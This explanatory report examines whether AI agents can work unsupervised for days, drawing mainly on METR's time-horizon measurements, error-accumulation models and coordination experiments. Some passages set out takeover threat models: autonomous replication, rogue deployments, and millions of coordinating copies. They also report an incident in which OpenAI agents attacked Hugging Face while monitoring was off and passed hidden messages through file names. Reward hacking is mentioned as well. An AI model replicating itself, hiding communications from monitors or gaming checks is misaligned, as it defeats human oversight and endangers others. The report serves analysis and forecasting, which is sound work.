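# Can many AI agents work unsupervised for long periods? Reliability, cost and coordination

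## The claim and the conditions it depends on

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or searching the web. The software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies already use agents to write and test software. Since a model is a file that anyone with the right hardware can copy, a company that can run one agent can usually run many.

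Much writing about AI, both hopeful and fearful, assumes that many capable models can work unsupervised for long periods, using computers and coordinating with one another. "Unsupervised" means that no human steers, corrects or approves the work between the first instruction and delivery. "Long" means days or weeks. The meaning of "many" varies more. In the experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), up to 80 agents worked on one project, while writers on risk speak of millions.

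Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, states the claim most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The "powerful AI" he describes can carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, as a good employee would, asking for clarification where necessary. It has every interface a remote worker has, including mouse, keyboard and internet access. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei first wrote this definition for an essay on the benefits of AI and reused it in one on the dangers. Agents would need most of the same abilities to take over a month of a firm's software work as to escape their developer's control.

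### Why arguments about catastrophic risk use it

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the argument from numbers in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He wanted to show that AI systems need not be cleverer than people to overpower them. His starting point is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a forecast of the computation that human-level AI would take, in which training a model costs far more than running it. Suppose that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy, once trained, needs 10^14 operations per second. The computation that went into training would then be enough to run copies for

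10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

Spread over one year, that is several hundred million copies, which Karnofsky compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

The division gives an amount of computing time. To treat that as a workforce, Karnofsky assumes that each copy can do anything a human working remotely can do, and that the copies coordinate against humans. He says little about how they would coordinate, beyond suggesting in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other. The total also depends on the model, since one that needs ten times the computation for each second of work gives a tenth as many copies. According to *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a takeover is plausible, but that conclusion probably doesn't depend on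 such huge numbers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has worked on what happens if a model spreads outside human control. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" for METR as the ability to do all of the following without help:

- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online;
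- turn that income, or anything else it controls, into more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

They worry that nobody can easily bound the harm from such a system, because it may run for years in thousands or millions of copies. Some of the harms they list, such as ransomware and blackmail, take little skill and become serious when enough copies attempt them, so this argument can hold even if each copy is quite unreliable.

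In 2023, agents completed only the easiest of METR's twelve test tasks, but that result is now out of date. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested models in the third quarter of 2025, it found several replication skills improving, though only in controlled, simplified environments (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, examines a nearer danger, the "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

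Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, start from the same fact as Karnofsky, that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of copies, and focus on what can go wrong when agents interact. Agents with the same goal may fail to cooperate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that ought to compete may collude. To test the first failure, they ran a small driving experiment with two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one version to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. They blocked the road even though each driver was following its own rules correctly. The experimenters chose the conflicting conventions, so the failure rate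 can't be used to predict how agents today would perform.

This argument does not require agents to coordinate well, because agents that are numerous and independent enough to matter but bad at working together would pose their own hazard. The subject is also no longer purely hypothetical. Will Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* how OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during tests for which OpenAI had switched off its monitoring. The agents passed hidden messages through file names in a compromised system.

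### The agent loop on one small task

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its instructions and memory and restarts it. The harness also provides tools, which are operations it performs when the model's output calls for them, such as running a command, reading a file or searching the web.

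Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of an agent repairing login code. The agent receives a one-line bug report asking it to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts.

1. The harness sends the model the bug report, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model asks to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the output, three failures, to the record of the session.
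3. The model asks to read the login code and the file of tests. The harness adds the contents of both.
4. The model writes a change to the login code and asks to run the tests again. All three pass.
5. The model replies that it has fixed the bug. The reply contains no request for a tool, so the loop ends.

A harder job follows the same pattern with dozens or hundreds of requests. At each step the model works from a growing record that the harness sends it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes the consequences for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The total text sent over a session rises with the square of its length, although the provider can avoid most of the extra computation by reusing work on the part that has not changed. The record also approaches the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens, read and written, that a model can take into account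 at one time. Near the limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost in the summary, and advises them to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness sends every time.

In an ordinary session, the agent stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information, and the user then takes over, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*. In the login example, the tests also check the model's judgement. They are a verifier, meaning any test, program, model or person that decides whether work is correct. If there are no tests and no user is waiting, the model's own judgement may be the only check on the work.

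One of the tools can start another agent. The agent that hands out the work is called an orchestrator, and the agent that carries out one piece and reports back is a subagent. In Anthropic's harness, the subagent begins with a fresh record, sees none of the orchestrator's history and returns only its final answer. That saves space in the orchestrator's context window, but the orchestrator has to pass on everything the subagent needs to know. A GPT-4 agent that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 failed to do this when asked to write a phishing email to a Harvard student, who had agreed to take part. It delegated the background research without mentioning Harvard, the subagent researched a different person with the same name, and the email used that person's details.

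An agent team is several agents working toward one goal at the same time, either under an orchestrator or as equals. According to Anthropic, agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and a defined answer, but struggle when they must deal with long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

### Running time, task length and human help

When someone reports that an agent "worked for eight hours", they may mean that the program ran for eight hours, that it finished a job that would take a person eight hours, or that nobody intervened for eight hours. These durations can be very different. An agent can finish an afternoon's worth of human work in ten minutes, or spend two days retrying or waiting for a slow test to produce what an expert could have done in a morning. A session can also last a week because a person corrects the agent every twenty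 minutes.

An Anthropic study of its coding agent Claude Code, which The Greek Courier reprinted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), has a figure for each:

| Quantity | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | How long the agent keeps going before it stops | About 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile in Claude Code; the median is much shorter |
| Task length | How long the task would take a skilled human | Nearly 5 hours, at a 50% success rate, for Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's tests |
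| Human help | How often people step in | 3.3 interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August |

The five-hour figure is a time horizon, the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. The figure does not mean that Opus 4.5 ran for five hours, and newer models have exceeded it. METR's tests also involve no human interaction, whereas in Claude Code the model pauses to ask questions and users interrupt it, so the 42 minutes partly reflect how people choose to work. Sources also define "turn" differently. Anthropic's guide for developers uses it for one pass through the loop, while Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the model's closing reply.

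Agents can run with varying amounts of human help. Anthropic's harness can require a person's approval for every tool that is not on an agreed list. It can also allow file edits but require approval for other commands, have a second model handle the approvals, or run nearly everything without approval. Anthropic reserves this last setting for isolated environments where the agent cannot damage anything important. For larger operations, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* an orchestrator that works through a backlog while people step in only when something fails. He calls this "management by exception".

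A run still counts as unsupervised if a second model grants the permissions. If a person steps in only when something goes wrong, the run counts only until that happens, because a person who rescues a failed run is supplying the ability the agents are claimed to have. Small interventions are easy to overlook. In METR's phishing test, the evaluators described almost no human intervention across more than a hundred actions by the agent, but they had overridden ten of the model's refusals, about 6% of its actions.

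### The six premises

The claim breaks down into conditions that researchers can test separately.

1. **Long tasks.** Agents can complete tasks that would take a skilled person days or weeks, with a probability high enough to be useful.
2. **Contained errors.** The failure rate, meaning the chance of a fatal error per step or per unit of work given that none has happened yet, is low enough for a run of many steps to survive. Lesser mistakes get repaired along the way.
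3. **Continuity.** The agent keeps hold of its goal, its instructions and what it has already done after the record outgrows the context window. It can also operate the programs and websites that the work requires.
4. **Checking.** A verifier other than a human can tell good work from bad, and agents do the work instead of finding a way to pass the check without it, which researchers call reward hacking.
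5. **Coordination.** Several agents can divide a project, pass on what the others need and combine the results without getting in each other's way.
6. **Cost.** The cost per successful task, which is total spending on attempts and checking divided by the number of tasks done correctly, stays below what the work is worth to whoever pays for it.

*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, identifies several of the same weak points, including errors that accumulate from tool to tool and memory that depends on a temporary context window.

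The claim that a single agent can complete a week-long job depends on every premise except coordination. The same is true for a thousand agents working on unrelated jobs, or on a search that splits into independent parts, such as looking for security flaws in separate programs. Coordination becomes necessary when one agent's work depends on another's, as in most large software projects. Running more agents still affects the other premises. Spending grows with each copy, and agents that share a model, instructions or an environment may all make the same mistake at once, a correlated failure that can't be detected from a single run.

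Strength in one premise can make up for weakness in another. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task, and a reliable automatic test identifies the successes. If the attempts fail independently, ten of them give a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^10), at ten times the cost of one. Without the test, the operator can't tell which of the ten answers, if any, are right. If the attempts all fail for the same reason, the extra nine don't help. The reliability required also depends on the use. A blackmail operation with thousands of copies of an agent can discard most of its attempts, but one conspicuous mistake may end a rogue deployment that has to stay hidden.

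## How long a task an agent can complete

Most of the evidence on the first premise, that agents can finish tasks that take days or weeks, comes from METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR first plotted the horizons of successive models against their release dates in March 2025, and the chart has been influential well outside the field. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to build support for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026).

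### How METR calculates the horizon

METR first times human contractors, who are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In the original study, they were paid extra for speed or success. An attempt counted as a failure if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*.

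A typical task gets about four human attempts. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long rather than the five an ordinary average would give. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

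Then the agents try. The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), has 228 tasks, which take a person anything from a few seconds to about 30 hours. METR runs each agent six times on every task, and a program scores the results. Human reviewers go through the runs that look like reward hacking and change the scores where necessary. To this record of successes and failures METR fits a curve:

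success rate on a task of length t = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time. It starts near 100% for very short tasks, falls towards zero for very long ones, and passes through 50% where t equals h. So h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off around it. Solving the equation for a success rate of 80% gives the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

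80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The two horizons can differ widely. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (reported on LessWrong by tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a β of about 0.8, and hence a success rate of 89% on ten-minute tasks and 26% on eight-hour ones. The gap was wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's first estimates, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%.

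The 80% figure is also the less reliable of the two. The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the data separately, and better performance on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. One of the original paper's main authors conceded this in a reply to critics that METR published in late 2025, and called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". A critical reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks than it has.

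The logistic curve is also not based on a theory of why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and also tried a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. Both curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary of one benchmark. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* says that many other curves fit METR's data reasonably well and still produce exponential growth in horizons from model to model.

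### What a five-hour horizon means

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages, and they have less to look up. METR does not report how long the agents take because that varies with the harness and the company running the model.

The number also depends on what METR counts as one task. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand people could each solve one problem without knowing what the others had found. METR says the same of searching ten million words of text for a few facts. Its example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. One-hour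 horizons are therefore no evidence that a thousand agents could build one large system together.

A 50% success rate on five-hour tasks could mean that the agent has an even chance on each task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR's data fall between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if attempts failed independently. An agent that can never solve a third of the tasks of a given length will complete at most two thirds of them, however often it tries.

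METR bases a task's length on how long it takes contractors who have never seen the code before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project might be much quicker. An agent with an eight-hour horizon is therefore some way short of doing an experienced employee's day of work, even counting only the programming.

### The series to May 2026

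METR's chart begins with OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, which had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By March 2023 GPT-4 had reached about three and a half minutes. The later figures are these, with the month in which METR first listed each model:

| Model | Listed | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
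| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first three rows are re-estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, so the figure for GPT-5 is higher than in METR's first report on it, and the figure for Opus 4.5 is higher than the 4 hours 49 minutes METR originally published. All three estimates predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves.

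To get the intervals, METR resamples its data many times, randomly choosing families of related tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts, and fits the curve again each time. The results vary widely for recent models because those models fail few of the suite's tasks, even the long ones, so the data barely constrain where the curve should cross 50%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours but did not take the number literally, noting that the suite was nearly saturated. By her count, it had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

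Many forecasts use the rate of growth, and that also depends on which tasks METR includes. In the original chart the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which multiplies it by three or four each year. Recent growth has been faster, but how much faster changed when METR moved to the larger suite:

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
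|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 131 days means a sevenfold increase in a year, and doubling every 89 days means a seventeenfold increase. The trend steepened because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the tasks it added probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Changing the software around the model made less difference than changing the tasks, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better in METR's old testing system than in its replacement.

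### The update of November 2026

By the spring, METR had run out of tasks that were long enough. On 20 November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new task suite, TH2, adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite.

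*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, which multiplies it by about ten in a year. A working week of 40 hours would be two and a half times the minimum that METR gave for Mythos Preview in May. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance of passing 40.

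The original paper extended its trend to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in about 2030. Reaching that from 40 hours would take about two more doublings. If the present rate held, those doublings would take seven or eight months, and models would reach a working month in the middle of 2027.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the working-week figure. Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, so a "week-long" task is usually one that somebody judged would take a person a week. The figure also describes work whose results can be checked automatically. The models still fell short on the handful of new tasks that call for judgement, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use.

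### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, and that each doubling of human time increases difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the TH1.1 data using item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the students are 26 AI models and the questions are METR's 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian used human time as a predictor of difficulty and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data.

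The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. On METR's chart, a rise in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same size as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold, but the first needs a much smaller improvement in the model. Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted results left out of the fitting better than a refined version of METR's did, on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

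That mainly affects the history of the chart, since the best models passed this region long ago. It is also a reason not to trust the other end of the scale, because the line may not stay straight beyond the 30 hours that TH1.1 covers. Another flat stretch among tasks of 50 or 100 hours would make horizons rise sharply with little real improvement in the models, and a steep stretch would make horizons stall while the models kept improving.

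Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. When they plotted their estimates of each model's ability, without converting them into hours, the points fell almost exactly on METR's chart. They argue that METR may have been tracking ability fairly well, and that the problem is expressing it in hours.

Outside METR's collection of tasks, the link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI can be much weaker. METR found little correlation when it applied the method to questions about videos, and a 2026 study cited by Nguyen and Fithian reported the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, which uses real freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should be a reasonable proxy for hours of work. The METR author who mentions this result had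 no explanation for it.

Time horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In METR's 2025 comparison, they were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. A horizon of a working week on software tasks therefore doesn't imply the same horizon across a remote worker's job.

### Long tasks with few measured times

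In TH1.1, 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and these tasks determine the horizon of any recent model. METR had timed people on only five of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, worked out how much this matters. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. The reanalysis, posted on 29 November, treats it as uncertain, and follows the uncertainty through to the final numbers. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable:

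- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%.
- Taking account of failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's speed and another's would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

By that last measure, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The estimated growth rate still holds, because an error that lengthens all the tasks by the same factor changes the horizons of old and new models equally in proportion.

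METR's author had already made much the same defence in the late-2025 reply. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even fairly large timing errors hardly change the slope, which is what the paper set out to estimate. The author admitted having "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR left out people's failed attempts because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, though the author agreed that counting those attempts would raise the estimated task lengths.

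An error that affects only the long tasks would be more serious, and neither side can rule it out. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizons of recent models have been growing faster than the chart shows. Testing this would require data that METR has not released.

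Even with perfect human times, past results would be a weak guide to how the trend continues. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth models to the TH1.1 results and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. Other forecasts built on the chart share this uncertainty. As of late 2025, in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, changing one assumption about whether doublings get easier could move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The projection of a working month by mid-2027 is equally subject to this uncertainty.

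Some critics think METR understates progress. People also fail at long tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with people's actual success rates instead of a fixed 50%. It defines the horizon as the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's contractors. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But METR notes that the contractors' failures often had little to do with the difficulty of the task, so this comparison probably favors the models.

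### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's older tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that a program can't score. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks inherently favour clearly defined work, and that OpenAI and Google measure far shorter time horizons inside their own companies.

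METR accepts much of this criticism. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. The late-2025 reply argues that the problem is deeper, because companies can train their models on anything that a program can grade. A benchmark with automatic grading will therefore tend to overstate the models' abilities unless its designers can make tasks more realistic than the companies' training material. TH2's open-ended tasks partly address this, but METR has only a few of them.

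The horizon can also understate what agents can do on clean tasks. Cotra lists several very well-specified projects that agents had carried out by early 2026, including a web browser, a C compiler and the conversion of a huge game to a new system. Each would take a person weeks or months. The agents' versions were imperfect, but they were better than a 12-hour horizon would suggest.

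## How errors add up over a long run

A task that takes a week consists of many steps, and on the simplest account the agent has to get every one of them right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of completing n steps = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of completing 1,000 steps without an error. It completes 10,000 steps without an error about once in 22,000 attempts. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a version of this argument against language models in 2023, under the heading "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

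Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, read the same formula more optimistically. Solved for the number of steps that an agent completes with probability s, it gives

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At s = 50%, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can complete a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% it can complete 693, and at 99.99% about 6,900. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a test of short questions, but it makes feasible tasks ten times longer. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to be slowing while the length of the tasks agents can finish grows exponentially.

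Both readings assume that any error makes the run fail, that the failure rate stays constant, and that failures are independent. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and correcting them changes the numbers a great deal.

### The half-life model

Real tasks rarely come with a countable number of steps. The philosopher Toby Ord got around this by using human time instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

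success rate on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, which is also the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under the formula, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. He judged that the half-life curve fit METR's data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one parameter fewer.

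In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis that had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to the same data:

success rate on a task of length t = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k = 1, this is the half-life model. A k below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and a k above 1 means it rises. The fitted k was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

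The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the working week reported for the best models in November 2026, the three curves give these task lengths:

| Success rate | Half-life | Logistic (β = 1) | Weibull (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 13 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
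| 25% | 80 hours | 120 hours | 127 hours |

The logistic figure for 99% is uncertain. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. On a logistic curve, that range means an agent that completes a week-long task half the time may have a 99% horizon of only 6 to 24 minutes.

Under the half-life model, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord put this delay at roughly four years when horizons were doubling every seven months. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported for the newest models, the delay would be a little under two years.

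Nobody can yet check these figures directly. An author of the original paper, writing for METR, estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length. Passing all 300 would show, with 95% confidence, only that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but that would show only how fast they grow, not their present length, which Ord calls "deeply uncertain".

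### Whether agents fail more as they go on

A Weibull k below 1 has two possible explanations. An agent that survives the early part of a task may become less likely to fail, which would be good news for long runs. Or the failure rate on each task may stay constant, with some tasks harder than others. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of 100 hours. The agent fails 25% of all tasks in the first hour. By the eleventh hour it has failed nearly all of the hard tasks, so almost all those remaining are easy and the failure rate is below 1% an hour. Ord had raised this second explanation in a footnote to his first paper.

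Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever METR's slope parameter β is below 1, the horizon curve is equally consistent with a failure rate that falls, stays level or rises within each task. The slope was below 1 for 19 of the 20 models Zhao examined in METR's current data, so the curves alone can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, completing a task in both of two separate attempts is as hard as completing a task twice as long once. If succeeding twice is easier than completing the longer task, the failure rate must be rising. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate. The results pointed to a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao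 kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

The test also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao checked this kind of assumption on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The model attempted 100 problems eight times each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version, and the first 24 steps were the same in both. It got those steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in only 573 of 800 at the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap between 48-step and 96-step versions. The biggest single cause was the longer list of numbers in the instructions, although for Qwen3-8B it added only 144 tokens. Both models were small and did only arithmetic, without tools, but if real tasks follow the same pattern, some of what looks like accumulating error is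 due to long tasks being harder from the start.

A model's past mistakes can also lead it to make new ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then fed them one word at a time and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of those tested this way, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free after 15 turns. To find out why, they rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes a model saw, the more new ones it made, and larger models were no less prone to this.

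Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also do far more in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 was making about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Addition is much simpler than most of what an agent does, so this is closer to an upper limit on reliability than to a typical rate.

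Tasks that use tools provide weaker evidence. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine mostly older models on synthetic tasks and found that accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Yet a constant failure rate was the best simple description of overall success in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. A curve drawn from final results can therefore look like a constant failure rate even when agents get worse during a run.

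### Success on longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports the largest experiment on reliability and task length. Ten open models made 23,392 attempts at 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. With a standard agent loop, average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. The three best models still completed around 80% of the longest tasks.

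Khanal and colleagues' calculation doesn't support their description of the decline as "super-linear", meaning faster than independent errors would produce. They treat tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as about four times as long as tasks of up to five minutes, when they are at least six times as long and usually far longer. If the failure rate per human minute were constant, a success rate of 76% at five minutes would fall to about 0.2% at two hours, but the observed rate fell only to 52%.

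The kind of work explains part of the difference. On a scale that gives credit for partly finished tasks, scores for software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while scores for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. In the study's pilot, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes might need four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person the same time might need 15 to 25. The number of things an agent has to get right may therefore predict failure better than the time a person would need, which would make any formula based on hours less reliable.

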